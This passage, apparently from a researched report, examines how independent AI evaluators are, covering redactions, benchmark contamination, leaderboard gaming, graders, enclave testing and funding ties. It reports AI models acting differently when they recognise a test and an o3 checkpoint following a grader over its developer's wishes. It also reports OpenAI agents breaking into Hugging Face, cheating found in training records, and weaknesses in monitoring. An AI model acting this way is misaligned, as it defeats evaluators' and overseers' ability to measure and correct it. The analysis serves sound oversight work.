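METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. It disclosed both, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't see several key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing) or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. METR could share its main conclusions about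 risk freely, but it wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop AI R&D from continuing to accelerate over the next year. This is perhaps the most alarming conclusion in the assessment and one of the hardest for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does, but readers cannot tell whether he is right. In the Meta study, by contrast, the academics had final say over their papers but never received the raw data on individual users.

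Anthropic also influenced what METR measured. They had planned a check on how the company divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic cancelled it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR can point out where something has been redacted, but nobody can say what a cancelled check would have found.

### Two versions of a risk report

METR's private access also let it compare Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the company's private version. The public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two, as Brinsa recounts. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said a figure above two was plausible. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would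 have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was accurate but gave a different impression from the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this danger.

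METR had found something similar in October, when it reviewed another part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might act against their developers' wishes when the stakes are high. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

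In both reviews, the private material was less reassuring than the public material. Anthropic may have withheld it for another reason, since examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade the monitors. Still, readers should not assume that withheld evidence is as reassuring as what was published.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to make up for this by seeing the evidence and publishing "reasoned conclusions" about it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

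This argument is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast should not want every competitor to have Anthropic's methods. But withholding them also benefits Anthropic commercially, and an outsider can't tell which reason led to a given redaction. Companies also differ in what they withhold. Later in November, OpenAI published data on how well its models had learned to predict text over time, a basic measure of progress in training. It is unclear whether Anthropic's redactions covered anything equivalent.

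Companies also worry that an evaluator who works with several of them could leak one company's secrets to another, even unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues think this risk would be lower with safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are a good answer to a company that is reluctant to show evaluators something, but they don't help with publication, because competitors can read any figure in a public report.

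Even when findings stay unpublished, they can be shown to someone besides the company and its evaluator who has the power to act on them. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand METR's unredacted report, along with everything else Anthropic knows on the subject. American drug companies have long worked under a similar rule, since the FDA sees trial data that competitors don't.

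### Is METR independent enough?

Before the October arrangement began, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Under the stricter rules for financial auditors, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

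In another example, from the November assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Few people have the right skills, so this was probably the best METR could do, but it hardly removes the concern about conflicts of interest.

METR's published criticism is evidence that it is not simply captured by its host. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also criticised the August report.

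The lack of authority is harder to answer. Amodei's pledge compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors act under the law, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes a report, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Even during the autumn assessment, Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

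### Minimum conditions

On 18 September, a few days after the pledges and before any of the contracts, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from several evaluators. The letter sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.
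- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. The company may redact only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board.
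- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out the company's own risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest on access. OpenAI does well on variety, with four organisations studying different problems. Goodfire might not meet the first condition if its work for OpenAI counts as significant business. Transluce can contact the board committee directly, which meets part of the third condition. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models violates the rest of that condition, because it covers even results that would harm no one if published.

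The November redactions are harder to judge. The letter permits redactions to protect intellectual property, and a method for speeding up AI research surely qualifies. But the letter permits them only to protect "critical interests", while the agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, with no outside body to decide whether a given figure was critical.

The letter seems to anticipate METR's worry about future access, since its fourth condition covers retaliation. But the condition's examples of retaliation are lawsuits and loss of funding, and METR takes no payment from the companies for this work. A company that wanted to punish METR could decline to invite it back. Evaluators are also in a weak position to bargain over terms. Three senior people at Transluce signed the letter, and two months later Transluce accepted OpenAI's terms.

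## Who builds the tests and tools used to judge AI?

An evaluator with full access to a model still needs something to test it with, and AI companies often supply that too. They may write the test items, such as maths problems or requests for help with a crime. They may also write the software that runs the test and gives the model its tools. Few evaluators can afford to have people mark thousands of answers, so a model often grades them, and an AI company may have trained that model. Companies may also build the tools for searching transcripts, the records of everything a model wrote and did, which can be too long to read in full.

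AI companies have good reasons to build the tests themselves, because they know their models best and can pay for expensive tests. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose asking first who can build a given test and then who is suitable, since a company that assesses its own models has a conflict of interest.

### A benchmark retired by the company that curated it

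SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software projects. The model changes the project's code to fix the bug, and a program then checks the fix by running tests the model has not seen. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to review the problems and keep 500 that were clear and fairly graded. Other AI companies soon reported their scores on this set, called SWE-bench Verified.

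The companies did not all run the same test. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. A model that solves 400 of the 500 scores 80%. If its developer leaves out 23 problems that the model would have failed, it scores nearly 84%. Leaving out 23 problems could not raise that score further, but companies have advertised leads smaller than this increase.

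In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI was probably right, and it was criticising its own work. Still, a company that both curates a benchmark and competes on it could promote the benchmark while leading and criticise it after falling behind, though there is no sign that OpenAI did this.

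OpenAI has also shown how much a model's familiarity with test problems can affect its score. Its GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can take advantage of flaws in software. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra* that exposure to past flaws might affect such results, so it built a version without them. The model scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may just be harder to exploit, but outsiders can't easily check because OpenAI's new test is internal.

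### Who could see FrontierMath?

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept unpublished, so that models could not learn the answers. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. In a new version of its paper the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support.

Epoch AI gives its account of the agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch may test any company's model but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it received only shortly before the o3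 announcement, and even then it did not explain how much OpenAI could see.

It did so in January 2025, after *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the secrecy. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

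Several people on the forum pointed out that a company could keep this promise and still use the problems to raise its score. Without training on them, it could run the benchmark on every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that helped. A rival without the answers gets a score only when Epoch tests its model. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's 25% was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until the held-out problems were ready.

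Comparing scores on the two sets is a simple check. If OpenAI's access inflated its scores, its models should do worse on problems whose answers only Epoch has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the results for GPT-5.4 Pro, with Tier 4 as the hardest level:

| | Problems whose answers OpenAI has | Problems whose answers Epoch holds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
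| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The difference in the lower tiers is in the direction that inflated scores would produce, and the difference in Tier 4 is in the opposite direction, but Epoch found neither statistically significant. With only 53 problems held out in the lower tiers, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. The check could therefore detect blatant cheating but might miss an advantage of a few points.

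In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. These errors are the most serious known fault in FrontierMath, and they seem to have nothing to do with OpenAI's money. Although expert mathematicians had written and vetted the test, people had compared models on it for a year and a half while many of its answers were wrong.

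By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 98% on the corrected Tier 4, equivalent to 40 of its 41 unpublished problems. At least 13 of those should be problems OpenAI has never seen, so its access cannot explain a score that high. But Tier 4 can no longer show whether one top model is better than another.

### Twenty-seven private tries

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, avoids fixed test items altogether. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena (now called Arena), uses the votes to give each model a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often one model will win:

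P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

With a lead of 100 points, a model should win about 64% of the time, and with a lead of 11 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies tested many unnamed versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. In the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking, or 43 including a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic groups.

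Private testing can let a company raise its published score through luck, just as it could look safer by commissioning several risk reports and publishing only the most favourable. The team demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

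LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose between noisy scores will choose the higher one. LMArena's better argument is that luck fades as new votes come in. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero with more votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger gain, but their paper gives it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena says the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena seems to be mostly right about luck.

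Private testing also helps a company find the version that voters prefer, and new votes will not remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may just have the most appealing style. A company with 27 tries can fit its model to the voters, much as cigarette makers fitted their filters to the smoking machine.

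The companies also receive visitors' questions, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 30% combined. When the team trained a small model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result does not show that the model would rise in the ranking itself, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes in the ranking.

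LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena's systems could handle. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address companies picking their best score.

Arena has since improved its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. A company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that voters tried. But companies may still test several versions, and only they receive the scores of the ones they drop. Singh and colleagues had asked for all these scores to be made public, as drug trial results are in a registry.

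### The test software and the grader

The software that runs a test can change the result as much as the test items do. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that GPT-6 Astra earned that score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the standard software that treats every company's model alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% with software adapted to the model.

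The standard software allows a fairer comparison between companies. But the higher figure may matter more for judging how dangerous a model could be, because a criminal can write an adapter too. A company may write one only for tests on which it wants a high score.

If a company trains the software that grades its own model, using similar data and similar ideas of what counts as harmful, the grader may miss the same kinds of harm that the model does. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are harmful. A grader that catches 90% of the harmful answers will give a rate of 4.5%, close to the true 5%, while one that catches only 40% will give 2%. Grading more answers will not correct this error, but having people mark a random sample by hand can reveal it.

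A model can also learn during training what a grader rewards. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an experiment in which Apollo Research examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version followed the grader over the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version 87% of the time. One scenario is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to use the same grader for training and testing.

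MLCommons, an industry consortium, created AILuminate, a safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts. It kept the prompts and the grading model from the companies it tested, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The companies still have some influence over the criteria because MLCommons defines the hazards in working groups. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Google and Anthropic among the participants.

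Tools that search transcripts can also have blind spots. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company searched old training records for cheating. MINT Research reports that OpenAI found more cases after it improved its search tool using what it learned from the incident. An outside evaluator using OpenAI's earlier version would probably have missed some of the same cases.

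### Is open code enough?

AI companies and governments both publish testing software that anyone can read and change. The UK AI Security Institute built Inspect. The evaluator provides the test items and the scoring rule, and Inspect sends the items to the model, runs the model's tools and records what happens. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, builds on Inspect and does more of the evaluator's job. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model then plays the user and makes up the documents and tools that the tested model encounters, and another reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception.

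Petri's maker has more influence over a result than Inspect's maker does, because Petri comes with instructions about what to look for and how to score it. Outsiders can read and rewrite these instructions, so a crude bias in Anthropic's favour would be easy to spot. A bias in the model that does the scoring would be much harder to find. If that model is one of Anthropic's own, its weights are secret, and replacing it with a newer version could change the scores even if the published code stayed the same.

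Arena has published its ranking code, so anyone can check that it adds up the votes correctly, but the code doesn't show how many versions of a model a company tried and dropped. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends publishing enough for other evaluators to replicate a test where feasible. They would need the code, the test items, the settings, the exact version of the grader and access to the tested model.

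Whoever maintains a tool also chooses its default settings and decides which faults to fix first, so evaluators who use the tool depend on those choices. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath on Inspect, limits this dependence. Epoch gives the benchmark a new version number whenever it upgrades Inspect, so readers can tell which scores came from the same software. If a tool's code is open, an evaluator with enough programmers can also stop using a company's version and develop its own.

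### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-built test can fail if the model realises that it is a test and behaves better than usual, as Volkswagen's diesels did. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of some kind, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The evaluator will see misbehaviour in

10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2%

of the tests. Running ten times as many will only produce a more precise 2%. An evaluator who sees nothing but the model's answers has no way to know how many of the tests it recognised.

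AI models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the nonprofit AVERI, names models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that have done so. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written remarks about being tested in 0.8% of cases, while the model's internal signals indicated recognition in 6.5%, so an evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of the cases of recognition.

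Apollo and OpenAI have also tested whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, by editing o3's reasoning in the middle of a task. When they removed its thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the opposite edits had opposite effects, the changes are less likely to have come from editing alone. An ordinary customer can't run this experiment, because it requires being able to edit the model's reasoning.

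Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals. Apollo does such evaluations and would benefit from better access, but the evidence supports its argument. Even with access, an evaluator may not be fully independent. Anthropic has a method of suppressing the internal signals linked to recognizing a test, so that a model treats the test as real, and Apollo wants companies to offer outsiders the same function. An evaluator who used it would be relying on the company's tool, and would need access to the raw signals to check whether the tool works.

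### How the AVERI pilot worked

Outside evaluators also risk spoiling their own tests. When they send prompts to a company's model in the usual way, the company receives the prompts as readable text and may accidentally include them in its training data. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but companies almost never hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

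In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) announced a "double-blind" test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which Google was not supposed to see the prompts and AVERI could not see the model's weights. In medicine, the term means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug.

The test used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

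1. The company prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed digital fingerprint of its software. A changed program would have a different fingerprint, so they can check that it is running what they agreed to.
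4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secret material in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The owner may black out confidential parts, but a checking program confirms that these use only approved operations, which cannot send data out.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

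The prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so Google supplied neither the prompts nor the grader. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Encryption slows the computing by less than 5%, and the main burden was the human work of agreeing contracts and reviewing code.

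The pilot did not provide all the secrecy it was designed for. Rebuilding the model's software from open-source parts would have taken Google too much engineering, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. Enclaves are supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire against them, but here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and left these weaknesses to the technical report. More accurately, Google would have had to cheat deliberately to see the prompts. That is still an improvement, because accidental leaks are probably more common than deliberate cheating.

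The model was also small enough to run on one processor. The most advanced models need many processors working together, and the researchers have not yet extended the method to such a system. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI's founding paper, had warned that this kind of test needed to become much more efficient before it would suit those models.

The procedure also doesn't let customers check that the model they use is the one AVERI tested. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype built for that purpose, which also uses secure enclaves. Customers could not have learned much from the pilot anyway, because AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a score. AVERI also saw only what Gemini wrote, so it was no better able than before to tell whether the model had recognised the prompts as a test.

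## Who pays AI evaluators and AI safety researchers?

A secure enclave can hide an evaluator's prompts from an AI company, but the evaluator still needs money to pay its staff and run the models. Customers will pay to find out whether a model suits their business, but Leicht points out that this narrow market does not cover longer-term dangers. Donors, governments and the AI companies pay for that work, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few funders recur.

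### METR's donors and its free tokens

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from their employees.

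The ban on employees' donations is fairly new. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. She also said METR needed more money partly to compete with the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies, so by refusing these donations it gives up money it could use.

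METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, which let it use the companies' models without paying. Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell and that METR's would be worth many millions of dollars. When METR uses a company's tokens to test that company's model, this is like a carmaker lending a car for a crash test. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. Those tokens are a subsidy, and METR's costs would rise if a company stopped supplying them.

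An evaluator that takes no fee can still lack control of its report. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026 under an agreement that METR (2026) describes as unpaid. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff.

### Accenture is also a customer

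Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models pursue the aims Anthropic intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

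That is $200 million a year from each company if the spending is spread evenly. METR has about 35 employees, and the METR grant that critics object to most was worth $10 million. If the two companies spend what they expect to, evaluation funded by AI companies could soon be much larger than evaluation funded by donations.

In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The closest thing to a common pool is probably the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up to support outside research. A proposal in Tech Policy Press for a fund to pay independent assessors cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent because an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first.

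Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. TechInformed reported that, under an earlier partnership, Accenture was to train 30,000 of its staff on Claude. According to Anthropic, the two companies also agreed to jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design new AI products for its clients.

A large customer has some reason to want honest tests, because it suffers if the product misbehaves. But Accenture also sells services built on Claude, and a damaging report could persuade its clients to buy something else. Accenture would lose less than a firm that sold only Claude-based services, because it had announced a similar deal with OpenAI eight days before its deal with Anthropic.

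In October, Anthropic said that to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in around $70 billion a year, so an extra $200 million would be about 0.3% of its income, and by that measure it hardly depends on Anthropic. Enron also supplied only a small share of Arthur Andersen's income, yet the Andersen office that handled the account depended on it heavily. Faculty could come to depend on Anthropic in the same way.

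On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published a condition that embedded evaluators do no other significant business with the company. Accenture also fails this condition.

### An evaluator with a rival's money

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses this case to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. If Anthropic still has its stake, a competitor of OpenAI owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not rule out the arrangement, because it bans financial control only by the company under evaluation. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

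American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them.

It isn't obvious whether Anthropic's stake would push Goodfire to be harsher or easier on OpenAI. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might welcome a harsh report on it. But any Goodfire shareholder, including Anthropic, would want to keep OpenAI happy if they hoped it would buy Goodfire.

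### Donors who own part of Anthropic

The largest private funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research since 2017. The estimate is rough at best, because the article gives $336 million both as the total for AI safety and as the total for all of Coefficient Giving's causes. But Coefficient Giving has itself written that the field needs more funders.

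A group that relies on so few donors can lose its income quickly. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million left, enough for a little over two years at that rate. The drop may be less alarming than it looks, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. But even a financially healthy group whose income varies this much has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its main donor.

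Some of these donors also own part of Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first big funding round in 2021. Gyges reports that Coefficient Giving's main funders are Anthropic investors too. Their money has reached evaluators and safety groups by several routes, with a dash where the amount is unclear:

| Investor in Anthropic | Route | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
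| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs | METR | — |
| Jaan Tallinn | Direct | SaferAI, which scores AI companies' safety practices | — (he is its main funder) |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving, then a programme at the RAND Corporation | METR | $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | About $25 million in total |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving | Center for AI Safety | Nearly half its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 |

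METR's ban on donations from AI companies' employees doesn't mention the companies' investors, who may own far more of a company than an employee does. METR would turn down $100 from an Anthropic engineer, but it accepts grants recommended by a fund that one of Anthropic's earliest big investors supports.

SaferAI has an even closer connection to Anthropic. It has received money from Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board advises it on how to rate companies. It consistently ranks Anthropic first. But it has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to please the company.

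The donors have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, while METR's own interest is indirect and much smaller. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early in 2025. If that figure is right, a report that took 1% off Anthropic's value would cost the foundation $77 million, almost eight times the grant that METR received through RAND. METR would lose money only if the foundation then gave less to RAND and RAND gave less to METR, so Bass is wrong to conclude that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll".

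Because a foundation holds the shares, Moskovitz doesn't profit personally when they rise, but the budget for AI safety grants grows with Anthropic's value. This could soon matter more, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. METR's rule would keep it from taking the co-founders' money directly, at least while they work at Anthropic, but smaller groups may find it hard to refuse.

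Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but argued that nothing exists to prevent it. That goes too far, because Open Philanthropy published a conflict-of-interest policy that covers how staff investigate and recommend grants, although outsiders can do little to check how well it works.

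### Grants and fellowships from AI companies

AI companies also pay outside researchers directly. In 2024 Anthropic offered to fund people to build new evaluations, including tests of dangerous abilities. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted that it was unclear how Anthropic would share the results with the rest of the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have also run fellowships for people starting out in safety research, and Anthropic's staff mentor its fellows.

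Researchers on these fellowships can do honest and useful work, but the company influences the field by deciding which questions to fund and who gets a start. The cigarette companies' research council influenced cancer research in much the same way, without dictating results. Unlike the tobacco companies, the AI company also has computing power and unreleased models that research on advanced AI often requires and a university can't provide.

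*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, argues that large technology companies, like tobacco companies before them, used research funding to look socially responsible, influence what scientists study and find sympathetic academics. The paper compares the two industries' strategies but does not show that AI researchers with company funding reach conclusions more favorable to the companies. It also came out before most of today's AI evaluators existed.

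### Changing jobs

Many evaluators used to work at AI companies or for the charities that fund evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces these connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Page Hedley, for example, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and an AI programme director at the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, one of the twelve. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

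AEF-1's checklist asks only whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives several cases that this question missed. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's spring risk report, which covered OpenAI among other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI being used to persuade people, and OpenAI credits him in the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment also counted as a "no", though METR disclosed the talks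 elsewhere in its report.

None of this suggests that these people did anything wrong, and Cunningham's experience at OpenAI may have made him better at his job. The problem is that readers who relied on the checklist would not have known any of this. METR's policy sets a better test than AEF-1 does. METR asks staff to list all potential conflicts and then consider whether an outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less, though METR itself judges what that outsider would think.

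Marriages and friendships are harder to record on a form. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge about the investigation, but the connection still matters because METR has since started work inside OpenAI.

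### The argument over METR

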